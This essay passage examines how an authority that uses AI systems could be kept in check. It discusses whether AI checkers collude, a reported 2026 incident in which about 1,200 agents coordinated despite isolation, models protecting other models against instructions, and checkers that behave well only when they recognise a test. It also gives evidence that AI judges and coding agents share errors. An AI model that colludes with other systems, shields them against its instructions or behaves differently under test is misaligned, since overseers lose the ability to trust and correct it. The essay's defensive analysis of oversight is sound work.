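Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to produce a formal proof, because so many kinds of mind are possible. He accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect the world from stronger ones that someone else builds six months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems to design and test defences, so that stronger systems could do little damage when they arrived. Yudkowsky also warned that systems built to catch one another's lies have to think about deception. He thought building one system that thinks about a single engineering problem and never about minds would be safer, though still likely to fail.

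Much therefore depends on whether the systems in each branch have lasting goals. An adviser that answers one question and keeps no memory of it fits Drexler's description fairly well, provided that training has not given it aims its designers failed to notice. A system that commands the force fits poorly, because it might have to spend weeks pursuing a hidden weapon. Founders who accept Drexler's answer have more reason to use AI systems as drafters and critics than as commanders.

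### What one developer's agents can show

AI models tested in 2026 protected other models even when this went against their instructions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

The July incident is good evidence that having many agents does not by itself prevent them from coordinating, and that a developer can fail to keep its agents apart. Founders should test the barriers between AI branches by trying to send messages through them.

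The incident cannot show how often independently built systems would coordinate. Agents from one developer probably share much of their training, so each may expect the others to make the same choices, as copies of an AI soldier would. Systems with different histories might find it harder to trust one another. But the incident does not rule out coordination between them, and Yudkowsky's argument does not require them to be alike. A more direct test would have one company's system check another's, when both would gain if the checker ignored a violation.

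### Honest systems that make the same mistakes

AI branches can also fail together without any intent to collude, because several honest checkers may misread the same evidence in the same way.

Let n be the number of checkers and r the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they always err together. The number of independent checkers that would provide the same amount of evidence is:

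effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each checker's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. A correlation of r between the errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, which has the same effect as dividing the number of checkers by that amount.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven companies. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation of the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6.

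All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' majority answer was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. People often disagree about such sentences, so the majority view among people may sometimes be wrong. But Kohli also found an effective number of about two on a different task with fixed correct answers.

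More capable models can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving two sets of instructions to each of five small models. When the judges chose the better of two responses, their errors had a correlation of about 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.41 independent judges.

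Suppose two branches of the example authority each approve 10% of abuses. The chance that both approve the same abuse is 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9, where r is the correlation between their errors. This is 1% if their errors are independent, but about 6% if r is 0.56. With that correlation, the second branch stops about 40% of the abuses that the first approves, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

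A higher effective number does not always mean better decisions. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which raised the effective number to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. In an artificial test where judges with a shared bias helped produce wrong majorities, the effective number calculated from the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even as the decisions became less reliable.

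### Programs that fail together

Software engineers encountered this problem long before AI judges existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in difficult geometry, explained most of the shared failures.

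In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Forty-eight of their programs passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

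Voting still helped. On average, single programs failed 387 times and groups of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times, because two better programs could outvote a bad one. A group could still fail if two of its programs made the same mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much voting improves results, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and the figure fell to 24% when one model wrote all five programs. Changing the programming language or the instructions helped little. Most of the models were small or old, so the exact figures may not apply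 to the strongest systems.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest number a problem allowed. The same tendency would be dangerous in the example authority, because a new kind of weapon would be an unusual input for every AI inspector, and they might all miss it.

### Finding checkers with different weaknesses

The fact that AI systems come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and evaluate their systems with the same tests. An attacker who plants false material in public data, or finds a trick that works on several models, might therefore deceive more than one branch.

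The authority's auditors could measure shared errors directly by giving two AI branches the same 1,000 invented abuses, mixed in with real cases. If each branch wrongly approved 100 of them, independent errors would overlap in about ten cases, while a correlation of 0.56 would produce about 60 overlaps. The test would reveal honest mistakes but might miss collusion, since a system that recognised the test could behave well during it.

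A different kind of check may help more than another AI model. A chemical test does not depend on how a language model reads an inspector's report, although both could fail if someone mislabelled the sample. Human reviewers may also be more independent of one another than AI models are. Kohli estimated that ten people counted as four to six independent judges on the sentence tasks, about twice the figure for the nine models. But if the charter's list of forbidden equipment is ambiguous, people and machines may misread it in the same way.

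### When people can no longer oversee the authority

Human reviewers also share a weakness if the authority is much more capable than they are. Rost argued in 2026 that checks on such an authority fail together because they all depend on the same human capacity to oversee it. The example authority's assembly needs that capacity to question the service, its judges need it to weigh evidence, and its auditors need it to recognise a false record. If the service's plans became too complex for people to follow, all three would lose that capacity at once.

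Suppose an authority is subject to four checks that each independently miss 10% of abuses. All four would miss the same abuse once in 10,000 times. If there is also a 5% chance that nobody can understand what the authority is doing, in which case every check fails, the chance that all four fail rises to about 5%. A fifth check of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Drexler's architecture offers a partial answer. AI advisers could explain a plan that people could not analyse alone, and confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is often easier than finding it. But people would then depend on the advisers, and might not notice if the advisers colluded or all made the same mistake.

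Some checks require less understanding of the authority's reasoning than others. For example, a permission can expire on a fixed date. But people must still decide whether to renew it, and a far more capable authority might persuade them to do so. Founders could instead limit the authority's AI systems to abilities that people can oversee, but a state that secretly built stronger systems might then be able to defeat the authority.
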